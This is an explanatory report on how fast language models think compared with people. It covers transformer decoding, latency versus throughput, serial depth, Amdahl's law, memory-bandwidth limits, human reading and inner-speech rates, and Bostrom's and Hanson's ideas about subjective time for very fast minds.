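# Speed, serial depth and parallelism in AI cognition

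## How a language model computes, and what speed, depth and parallelism mean

A mind that runs on a computer can differ from a human mind in speed, serial depth and parallelism. Speed is how fast it thinks, serial depth is how many steps it can take one after another before it writes anything down, and parallelism is how many lines of thought it can run at once. People confuse these properties in everyday speech. For example, we call a service "fast" if it answers a million people a day, even if each of them has to wait, and we also call a program "fast" if it answers one person in a second.

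The AI systems this report covers are mostly large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They produce text one small piece at a time. They usually use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

### From a prompt to an answer

*Transformer Explainer* by Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) is an interactive guide that runs GPT-2, a small older model, in a web browser. One of its example prompts is "Data visualization empowers". The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, and this prompt has four: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The program then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds a second list to it that marks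 the token's place in the sequence.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. For each token, it scores the query against the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where softmax turns the scores into proportions and d_k is the length of a key vector. In this way, the vector for "powers" can gain the information that "em" came just before it. In the second step, a small network processes each token's vector separately.

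A model's weights are the numbers that turn a vector into its query, key and value, together with the numbers inside the small networks. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. They contain what the model has learned, while the information specific to a conversation is in the tokens.

After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the most likely tokens. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the most likely token, "visualize", has a probability of about 73 percent at a low temperature and about 22 percent at a high one, where four other tokens are close behind. Suppose the program picks "users" for our prompt. It appends "users" to the text and runs the layers again to get the next token, repeating this until the model produces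 a special token that marks the end. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The program keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so each new pass has only one new token to process.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that the model can take in at once. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the next token unless another program puts it back. Long prompts take a lot of computation because attention compares every token with every earlier one. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) say in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* that a 32,000-token prompt takes four times as much computation as a 16,000-token one.

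A transformer passes all the tokens of a prompt through its layers together, in a phase engineers call prefill. It then writes its output one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because it needs each token before it can compute the next. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced also had to read one token at a time. They needed n sequential steps to process a text of n tokens, whereas an attention layer needs a constant number regardless of length. This parallelism speeds up training and prefill, though not decode, and it let Vaswani and colleagues train their base model in twelve hours on eight chips.

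Current models often write a lot of text before they answer. Raschka, who writes books on building such models, gave a small example in an article of September 2026. Asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21, a model may first write down 5 and 5, find that their product is 25, and go back to try 3 and 7. This text is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and it serves as a scratch pad. The model generates it in the same way as any other text. Each token takes an additional forward pass and then stays in the context window, where later passes can use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit the extra computation with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

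An agent is a model in a loop with software that carries out actions. In Raschka's description of a model operating a desktop computer, the surrounding program sends the model a task and a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse click or a key press, and the program executes it and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats. Agents call other tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, in much the same way. The model is therefore computing for part of the time an agent works, and waiting for something else to finish for the rest.

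### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Nine cooks cannot bake one cake in a ninth of the time, because they can share only some of the work. Suppose a cake takes one cook an hour. Several people could share the weighing, chopping and greasing, which take 18 minutes, but not the mixing and baking, which must happen in order and take 42. Nine cooks finish the shared work in two minutes, so the cake is ready after 44 minutes. If each cook instead bakes alone in a separate kitchen, they make nine cakes an hour, but each cake still takes an hour.

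Latency is the time one result takes from start to finish, here 60 or 44 minutes. Throughput is the number of results per unit of time, which for the nine kitchens is nine times what one cook manages. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, regardless of how long each step takes. For example, the batter has to be mixed before it can go into the oven, no matter how many cooks there are or how fast they work.

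A language model's latency has three parts: the wait in a queue, the time for prefill, and the time for decode, which grows with the length of the answer. If the first token arrives after half a second and each later token takes another 0.02 seconds, a 500-token answer takes about 10.5 seconds. If the same machine works on a hundred such answers at once, it finishes between nine and ten per second, but each answer still takes about 10.5 seconds.

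*From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains that serving systems usually run the decoding steps of many users together, because a step for one user handles a single token and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. This raises throughput, but each answer arrives no sooner and may well arrive later. Agrawal and colleagues report that throughput gains claimed for earlier systems often failed to appear in practice, because the systems reached them only at delays that users would not accept. A single long prompt can also occupy the chips for so long that it delays other people's requests, a problem that *VPP* (2026) aims to reduce. A figure in tokens per second is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts the tokens in one answer or in all users' answers combined.

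Adding eight numbers is a small example of how latency relates to depth. It takes seven additions, so one adder needs seven steps. Four adders can add four pairs at once, then two, then one, finishing in three steps, and a thousand adders would still need three. In this pairwise method, the total work, W, is seven additions, and the longest chain of dependent additions, D, is three. With p processors that each do one operation per step, the job takes at least W/p steps and at least D steps. If communication takes no time, it can be done in at most W/p + D steps. Adding the numbers one after another takes seven dependent steps, which shows that a method's chain can be longer than the job requires.

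Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) apply this idea to neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a reasonable size limit, that computes the same function. This is the least time the computation could take if every element of the circuit had its own processor. They argue that a transformer computes a great deal in parallel but only a limited amount in series, except when it writes text.

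For a rough count, suppose a model has six layers, as many as each half of the 2017 design had, and treat one layer's processing of one token as one unit of work. (What should count as a step is a harder question, covered in the discussion of the forward pass.) If the model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes one token, it does 6,000 units of work, but the longest chain of units that must run one after another is only six. If it reads a prompt of one token and writes 1,000, the total work is the same, but all 6,000 units form a single chain because each pass has to wait for the token before it. Extra chips can therefore shorten the first job a great deal but hardly shorten the second.

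Problems differ in how much of their computation has to happen in sequence. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare a pile of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total computation may be equal. In the easy puzzles a solver can fill many blanks independently, so more processors help, while in the hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to fill them in order. They call the first kind of problem wide and the second deep, and they suspect that much of what people want from AI, including mathematical reasoning and planning, is deep. They also note that their formal arguments concern the general, worst case of a problem, so a shortcut may exist for most of the cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer that needs fewer sequential steps is sometimes good enough.

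### Amdahl's law

The cooks' disappointing 44 minutes follow from a formula that bears the name of the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who put forward the argument behind it in 1967. Let a job take one unit of time, and let a fraction f of that time go on a part that becomes s times faster while the rest stays as it was. The new time is (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole job speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

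For the cake, f is 0.3 and s is 9, so S is 1.36, or 60 minutes divided by 44. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

| Share of the job that gets faster (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

In the middle row, a project takes a person 100 hours, 95 of them spent thinking and five spent waiting for an experiment to run. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does the 95 hours of thinking in under six minutes. The project still takes it a little over five hours, nearly all of them spent waiting, so the whole project goes about 20 times faster. A mind a million times faster than the person would save less than six more minutes.

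The formula applies both when s is the factor by which a mind thinks faster and when it is the number of workers. In the first case f is the share of the time spent thinking, and in the second it is the share of the job that the workers can divide among themselves. These shares can differ greatly for the same project. Suppose that only 60 of the 95 hours of thinking divide into independent pieces, and the other 35 must be done one after another. A thousand workers at human speed then need just over 40 hours, a speed-up of 2.5, compared with almost 20 for the single fast mind. Real workers do worse, because they must also spend time telling each other what they have found.

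The law assumes that the job stays the same size. People who get a thousand workers often take on a larger job instead, as the nine cooks did when they baked nine cakes. Throughput can then rise by a factor close to the number of workers.

People and current language models differ in speed, serial depth and parallelism. A person's speed of thought varies little and can't be raised with better hardware, while a model's depends on the chips it runs on and how many other requests share them. People can follow a long train of thought silently, but a standard transformer makes only one pass through its layers for each token, so a longer chain of reasoning has to go through the text it writes. A person mostly works on two demanding problems one after the other, whereas an operator can run many copies of a model at once. People have to teach each other what they learn, but every copy of a model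 that loads new weights has what was learned in training them. People also tire during the day, while a model's weights don't change from one request to the next.

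## How fast AI systems think compared with people

The gap in speed between language models and people is much smaller than the gap between chips and neurons. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second. The clock of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies have used to run language models, ticks 1.74 billion times a second, which is several million times as fast. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as a person speaks and 19 times as fast as a person reads. By one estimate of inner speech, it is hardly faster than a person thinks.

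### Why the hardware ratio is not a ratio of thinking speeds

The speed of a single part is a poor guide to the speed of the whole, in both brains and chips. If a model on an H100 writes 80 tokens a second, the chip's clock ticks about 22 million times per token, so one tick is a tiny part of a thought. The firing of one neuron is too, because a brain has around a hundred billion neurons working at the same time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits of information a second, the same rate they estimate for a whole person's behavior.

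Clock speed has also improved less than other measures of chip performance. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?*, an essay that forecasts the language models of 2030, lists the chips that Nvidia released from 2016 to 2022. Over those years, clock speed rose only 20 percent, while the speed of reading from memory rose more than fourfold and the speed of arithmetic more than twentyfold.

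The hardware ratio does bear on what future machines could do. *LLMs Can Be Faster*, a comment on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought, since circuits switch much faster than neurons. It suggests picturing a virtual reality headset that draws a new view of a world every 10 milliseconds, instead of a chatbot that slowly types out its answer. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how fast any existing model is. That depends on what a chip does while a model writes, and it spends most of that time fetching numbers from memory.

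### What limits the speed of writing

To compute one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Some models use only a part of their weights for any one token, in which case only these active weights count. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. If B is the bandwidth and S is the size of the active weights, a model that writes one token per pass for one user can't write more than

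B/S tokens per second.

Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights and runs on a chip that reads 8,000 GB per second from memory. Reading the weights for each token takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most 80 tokens a second. A chip with a faster clock but the same memory speed would not raise this limit.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to phones. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB at four bits per weight, so a phone that reads about 77 GB per second can generate up to about 19 tokens per second. This is close to what current flagship phones achieve. Storing each weight in fewer bits raises the limit but sometimes reduces accuracy. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 GB to 35 GB, which quadruples its limit.

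The chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it reads the weights. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Memory limits the model to about 145 tokens a second for one user, while the arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Operators use this spare capacity by decoding for many users together, which is called batching. If 20 users share each reading of the weights in the 100 GB example, each can still get up to 80 tokens a second, for a total of up to 1,600. Each answer usually comes a little more slowly, though, because the chip also has to read the stored keys and values of every user's conversation.

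Actual speeds can be well below the formula's limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights writing for a single user. An L4, one of Nvidia's cheaper chips, reached about 81 percent of its bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27 percent. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the computer's ordinary processor, which can't start each small piece of work on the chip fast enough. On a fast chip with a small model, the limit can therefore be three or four times the actual speed.

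An operator can raise the maximum speed by spreading the model over several chips, so that each reads only its share of the weights. The chips then have to exchange partial results in every layer. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of decoding speed, counts the time for arithmetic, the time for reading memory, and unavoidable delays such as these exchanges. It assumes three exchanges per layer. Suppose the 100 GB model has 80 layers and each exchange takes five microseconds (a figure chosen for illustration). The 240 exchanges then add 1.2 milliseconds to the time for each token. The speeds below leave out the time for arithmetic.

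| Number of chips | Reading the weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 ms | 1.2 ms | 362 |
| 64 | 0.20 ms | 1.2 ms | 717 |

Going from eight chips to 64 only doubles the speed, and no number of chips could bring it above 833 tokens a second. Amdahl's law also applies here, because adding chips doesn't make the exchanges faster.

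Some companies build chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the processor itself. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that these chips exist because of the memory limit. Even the best chip with conventional high-bandwidth memory can't generate more than a few tens of tokens a second for one user with a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits. But SRAM takes up much more space per byte, so a large model has to be split across many SRAM-based chips, and the time they spend exchanging results matters again.

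A model can also produce more than one token each time its weights are read. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Text diffusion models start with a block of blanks or random tokens, fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, and improve the block over several passes. If such a model finishes a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it reads its weights 32 times instead of 256, which would raise the ceiling in the 100 GB example from 80 to 640 tokens a second. But each pass involves more arithmetic, and a model that makes too few passes can produce words that don't fit together because it chose them at the same time.

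OpenAI offers developers a fast mode for its flagship model that runs at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price, according to its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

These limits all apply to writing. During prefill, when the model reads its input, the GPU loads the weights once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. The 7-billion-weight model on the A100 can read around 10,000 tokens a second, or about 450,000 words a minute, but can write at most 145 tokens a second. A person would need more than six hours to read a 100,000-word novel. The model would need about 15 seconds if the novel fit into its context window, or somewhat longer with the extra attention computation that long texts require.

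### How fast people speak, read and think

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 for non-fiction. The figure of 300 words a minute, which textbooks had repeated for decades, came partly from short, easy passages and from college students. People read aloud at 183 words a minute, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180.

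Reading speed may be limited by how fast people can understand language rather than by their eyes. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study that compares reading with listening, reports that people still understand recorded speech well at up to 275 words a minute, which is close to the silent reading rate. Brysbaert likewise concludes that reading rates match the fastest rates at which people can listen. If so, people can understand roughly 250 words a minute, whether they read or listen.

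Typing is slower. The New York Times (2024) reports that a Finnish team analyzed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute. A small fraction typed 120 or more.

Inner speech is much harder to measure, because nobody else can hear it. Steinhardt takes his figures from a 1990 study by Korba, who estimated the rate at 380 words a minute, counting only the words that occur to people. These words are often fragments. Someone who thinks "milk, before five" may mean "I should buy milk before the shop closes at five". When Korba expanded the fragments into full sentences, the rate came to about 4,200 words a minute.

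The next table compares these rates with the speed of a model that writes 100 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute.

| Human activity | Words per minute | How many times faster the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 88 |
| Typing, fast | 120 | 38 |
| Speaking | 150 | 30 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 25 |
| Reading silently, non-fiction | 238 | 19 |
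| Inner speech, words as they occur | 380 | 12 |
| Inner speech, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 1.1 |

The last two rows describe the same thoughts but differ by a factor of 11. Which row is fairer depends on how much thinking a model does per word. A model that writes out every step of its reasoning in full sentences is comparable to the person in the last row with their fragments expanded, and its advantage almost disappears. If the model writes in a clipped style, the row above is a closer comparison.

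Much of what people do involves no words, so Zheng and Meister measure speed in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

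Tasks that need little movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Another champion memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

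The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough, and some other entries in Zheng and Meister's table are several times higher, with 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) got a lower figure using a different method in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long participants saw it, and estimated from participants' accuracy that the capacity to select and prioritize information is 3 to 4 bits a second. All of these figures are far below the billion or so bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the senses.

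The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Similarly, Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that when someone solves a Rubik's cube, the estimate counts the few decisions a second about which face to turn but not the fast, precise control of the fingers. Jiang also notes that the measurements all rely on behavior produced with people's natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or ideas. Zheng and Meister believe that no such stream exists and that the feeling of having one is an illusion. Twenty Questions gives them some support, because the player who thinks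 of an object has nothing else to do, yet seems to choose among only about a million objects, or 20 bits, in a few seconds. But a single choice from memory is a weak test of what happens during a long chain of thought, so the question remains open.

At the typist's conversion of one bit per character, a language model producing 100 tokens a second writes 375 characters, or 375 bits, a second. That is 38 times the fast typist's rate, the same ratio as in the table, because both calculations count letters. Bits are more useful for comparing tasks that don't involve text. They also show that brains and models both do an enormous amount of work for each choice. In the 100 GB example, the chip reads 800 billion bits from memory to pick a token that carries about four.

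### Steinhardt's forecast

In 2023, Steinhardt used a comparison of this kind to predict how fast language models would be in 2030. His human benchmark was the lower figure for inner speech, 380 words a minute, which he converted to about 500 tokens a minute. To measure the models, he and a colleague asked them to count upwards from one and stopped them after 100 to 1,900 tokens. They then fitted a line to the times, and its slope gave the time per token, separate from the delay before the first token.

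GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human benchmark. The smaller GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641, about three times as many. The test also included the open Pythia models, and the larger ones were slower. One with 12 billion weights wrote about 1,800 tokens a minute, while one with 70 million wrote almost 32,000.

Steinhardt's median forecast was that models in 2030 would produce words five times as fast as people think them, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. He chose five because he expected faster speeds to bring little further practical benefit, though he listed reasons for both higher and lower numbers. He put human thought at 500 tokens a minute, so five times that speed is 2,500 tokens a minute, or about 42 a second.

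OpenAI's models passed that mark within months, at least for a while. According to a reader's comment on the essay, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 wrote around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release, but later only about 1,200. Its speed depended on the model itself, how the company ran it and how many people were using it. *Human-Less LLM Serving* reports that in 2026 interactive services typically aim for a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token. That is 10 to 20 tokens a second, which is 1.2 to 2.4 times Steinhardt's benchmark and two to four times as fast as people read. These targets are the slowest speeds a service will accept, and they are based on what human readers need. The hardware can go faster. The 80 tokens a second in the single-chip example is almost ten times Steinhardt's benchmark.

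Steinhardt also argued that an operator could trade some throughput for much greater speed by splitting a model's large tables of weights into tiles and putting each tile on a different chip. He estimated that spreading GPT-3, a 2020 model, over 576 A100 chips would in theory make it 72 times as fast as on a single machine with eight of them, or about 30 times as fast after overheads. In general, he wrote, a model can run k² times as fast if total throughput falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that runs at five times human speed would run at 125 times human speed and do a day's worth of human thinking in under 12 minutes.

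This part of the forecast needs some caution. By the same rule, each fast copy replaces k³ ordinary ones, so 1.8 million copies at five times human speed become 14,400 at 125 times. The essay gives 360,000, which is 25 times too many. Hardware trends also worked against the method, as Steinhardt pointed out. Chips' arithmetic speed improved faster than their memory bandwidth, and his measure of the highest speed that tiling allows fell from 87 for the larger A100 to 7.2 for the H100. Still, OpenAI's fast mode shows that companies sell extra speed when customers will pay for it, though so far only by a factor of two.

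The least reliable number in the forecast is probably the estimate of human thinking speed. Had Steinhardt used 4,200 words a minute, GPT-4 would have been about a tenth as fast as a human, and his prediction for 2030 would have been slightly below half human speed. He noted that models were verbose, so each of their words conveyed less than a person's, but that they also produced code and arguments with references, which people write slowly. He suggested thinking of such a system as a sped-up worker with an unusual mix of skills rather than as a sped-up human.

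### Timing finished tasks

A meaningful speed-up factor compares the time that a model and a person need to do the same piece of thinking equally well. Tokens per second is not enough for this comparison because it doesn't measure the quality of the output. The smallest Pythia model, for example, writes almost 18 times as fast as the largest but can do far less.

How long a model takes to answer depends as much on how many tokens it writes as on how fast it writes them. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes five minutes to answer. A person who solves the same problem in four minutes is faster, even though the person speaks 30 times more slowly than the model writes. A model can also become faster at a task by needing fewer steps, without writing faster. OpenAI says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

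In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used RE-Bench to make an early comparison of the finished work of AI agents and human experts. Both were given the same machine-learning research tasks and the same time budgets. The results are usually summarized as showing that the agents were ahead with two hours and the people were ahead with more time. No single speed-up factor describes this result, because the agents were faster at reaching a modest score but slower at reaching a high one, and more hours might not have helped them at all. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, so the point at which people overtook them is weak evidence about current models. But the result is a good reason to ask how any claimed speed-up changes with task length.

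Newer timings mostly compare one model with another. OpenAI simulated how long its models take on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop computer tasks for AI agents. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent, with partial credit for unfinished work, while GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent. Astra, the newer model, was therefore almost twice as fast without a loss in score. Comparing its speed with that of people would require timing people on the same tasks and scoring their work in the same way.

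At 100 tokens a second, 40 minutes would be enough to write 180,000 words, about the length of two novels. Few office tasks call for that much text, so writing speed is a poor predictor of how long an agent needs. The agent also has to wait for programs to respond and for new screenshots, and it may spend time on steps that lead nowhere. Better software around the model can also save time. OpenAI reports that tasks on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, now finish 1.9 times as fast, and credits both Astra and an update to Codex, the program through which the model operates the computer.

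Counting actions is another way to measure efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI ran the model with its own settings for this result. Taking fewer actions saves a lot of time when each one involves a long wait, but it doesn't necessarily make a player quicker, because each action can take any amount of thought.

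Failed attempts also add time. Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to do a job that takes a person three hours, so it works 4.5 times as fast. If two attempts in three succeed, and someone spends ten minutes checking each one, a correct result takes 75 minutes on average, which is only 2.4 times as fast as the person. Better checking or a more reliable model would improve this figure more than a faster chip would, because part of those 75 minutes is spent on human checking.

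### Which ratio fits which question

How long an answer takes depends on the tokens per second a single user gets and on how many tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. The fair human comparison is a person writing the same text, and people write more slowly than they speak or read. For a lawyer with 10,000 pages of documents, the relevant measure is prefill speed. Here the model can be more than a thousand times faster than a person, but that doesn't show whether it notices what matters in the documents.

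Inner speech is the relevant comparison for estimating how much thinking fits into a fixed interval, such as the night before a decision. It is also the least certain comparison, because the human figure could be 380 words a minute or 4,200. It is the natural starting point for the next section, on subjective time, although neither figure establishes what a faster mind would experience.

Predicting when a job will be done requires comparing how long an AI system and a person take to finish work of equal quality, including waiting, failed attempts and checking. The ratio of these times varies from task to task and is usually the hardest speed ratio to measure. It can also be much higher or lower than the ratio of writing speeds, because a model may immediately produce an answer that a person would have to look up, or may take an hour on something a person would see at a glance.

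## Subjective time for a mind much faster than its surroundings

Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, k. A mind with a k of 1,000 can do almost 17 minutes of human thinking in one second. Despite its name, subjective time measures how much thinking fits into an interval, which may or may not also feel longer.

| Event | Clock time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
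|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels halfway round the Earth | 67 ms | 0.67 s | 67 s | 19 hours |
| A message crosses a slow network | 100 ms | 1 s | 100 s | 28 hours |
| A person says a short sentence | 3 s | 30 s | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| An experiment runs | 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| A person sleeps for a night | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months | 913 years |

Existing language models belong near the k = 10 column at best, and only if we compare their writing speed with the lower estimate of human inner speech. Nobody has built a mind that belongs in the other two columns.

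### Bostrom's fast mind in a slow world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a mind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as that person does, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, which assumes the thesis needs no laboratory work. At a million times human speed, the emulation does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The formula gives a similar figure, since eight hours times a million is 913 years.

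Bostrom then imagines that a human friend of the faster-than-human mind drops a teacup. At 10,000 times human speed, the mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, and has time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A fall of one meter takes 0.45 seconds, or 75 subjective minutes, so the friend must be holding the cup rather high.)

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, mentions that such a mind could cope with its slow surroundings by being very tiny or virtual. A virtual world can run as fast as the mind does, so a dropped virtual teacup lands after half a subjective second. Work on digital objects, such as software or mathematical proofs, involves fewer physical delays than work on bridges or vaccines.

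By the same arithmetic, a fast mind can converse more quickly with nearby partners. At a million times human speed, a question to someone on the other side of the Earth and the reply would spend 37 subjective hours in transit, even at the speed of light. If the partner is ten meters away, the round trip takes less than a tenth of a subjective second. But the partner has to be fast too, because a human in the same room would take 35 subjective days to say a short sentence.

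### Hanson's emulations and their speeds

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked out what a society of emulations might look like. He calls them ems, and an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed is a kilo-em. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and then applies standard physics and economics.

Hanson argues that a faster mind suits a smaller body. A brain controls an arm or leg well if it can react within about the time the limb naturally takes to swing, and smaller limbs swing faster. He assumes that height shrinks in proportion to mental speed, which gives a kilo-em a body between one and two millimeters tall. Gravity would seem weak to it. A person takes 0.6 seconds to fall their own height, while a 1.7-millimeter body takes 19 milliseconds, which is 19 subjective seconds for a kilo-em. Wind would seem stronger because a small body has a lot of surface for its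 weight.

Most ems would work in virtual offices and need no physical body, but distance still matters to them. Hanson argues that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. If a person reacts in r seconds, an em reacts in r/k, and a signal has to go to the other em and back at the speed of light, c. The greatest comfortable distance is then

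d = cr/(2k).

If r is a tenth of a second, d is 15,000 kilometers for ems at human speed, 15 kilometers for kilo-ems (Hanson's figure), and 15 meters for ems at a million times human speed. A kilo-em can therefore talk comfortably with anyone in its city without moving its hardware, but a much faster em can do so only with its neighbors.

The limit depends on how much delay one thinks ems would tolerate. *Henson On Ems* discusses an estimate by Keith Henson, who allows two subjective seconds and gets population centers with a radius of 300 meters. At a million times human speed, light takes two subjective seconds to cross a sphere of that size. Hanson accepts most of the calculation but rejects its premises, including that competition to seem sexy would push ems to run as fast as they could.

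Hanson expects cost to matter more. A brain uses a huge number of slow cells working in parallel. An engineer can therefore run an em (a brain emulation) slowly by having each fast circuit simulate many cells in turn, or quickly by giving each circuit fewer cells. Hanson concludes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, costs 1,000 times as much per hour as an em at human speed, but it also does 1,000 times as much thinking in that hour, so each subjective hour costs the same.

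An employer can then choose a speed to fit the job. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one fast mind can coordinate tasks that several slower ones would have to discuss. At very slow speeds, most of the cost is storing the em's memory, so slowing down further saves almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* puts his middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed at one ten-billionth of human speed. An em that had run at that rate since the universe began would have lived through about 17 months.

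Language models don't follow the proportional rule on current hardware. An hour of output in OpenAI's fast mode can cost four times as much as an hour at the standard speed, because the model writes up to twice as many tokens and each one costs twice as much.

Hanson also expects ems to separate by speed. If one em runs eight times as fast as another, a remark that takes the slower em one minute to make takes eight minutes of the faster one's time. Ems who talk often therefore gain by running at the same speed, and Hanson predicts a few standard speeds, each about eight times the next. Cities might divide into regions for different speeds, with faster ems mostly near the center, where distances are short. Since speed costs money and fast ems fill many senior jobs, he expects the speeds to become social classes. A slow em could still attend a fast meeting by temporarily moving to faster hardware.

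The book assumes that emulations arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities. The progress of language models since 2016 makes that order look unlikely. Speed-of-light limits apply to any fast mind, whether or not it started as a brain scan. The predictions about bodies, status and neighborhoods depend much more on ems being very similar to people.

### What a fast mind does while it waits

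At a high speed-up factor, thinking takes little time compared with testing. Suppose a chemist wants to find the right conditions for a reaction, and each trial takes an hour. She could run 20 trials, which takes 20 hours, or spend 30 hours on calculations that narrow the options to four trials, for a total of 34 hours. Trial and error is faster for her. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the calculations in under two minutes, so calculating first and then running the four trials takes just over four hours, while trial and error would still take 20.

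The mind finishes in a fifth of the chemist's time, although it thinks 1,000 times as fast, because the four remaining trials don't run any faster. Amdahl's law applies here too, except that a fast mind can sometimes shorten the slow part by thinking harder about which trials it needs. It can't eliminate the trials entirely unless the answer follows from what is already known. If the four trials don't depend on one another, running them at the same time on four sets of equipment would cut the total to about an hour.

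Simulation could replace some of the trials, but to a mind at 1,000 times human speed, ordinary computers also seem 1,000 times slower. A simulation that runs for an hour takes 42 subjective days, just as the experiment does. Hanson similarly predicts that ems would favor programs that run in parallel and largely give up those that have to run in sequence, since faster minds don't make individual circuits faster. A simulation therefore helps most when it is quick or divides well across many processors. It also has to be accurate, and researchers often run an experiment because they don't know enough to simulate the result.

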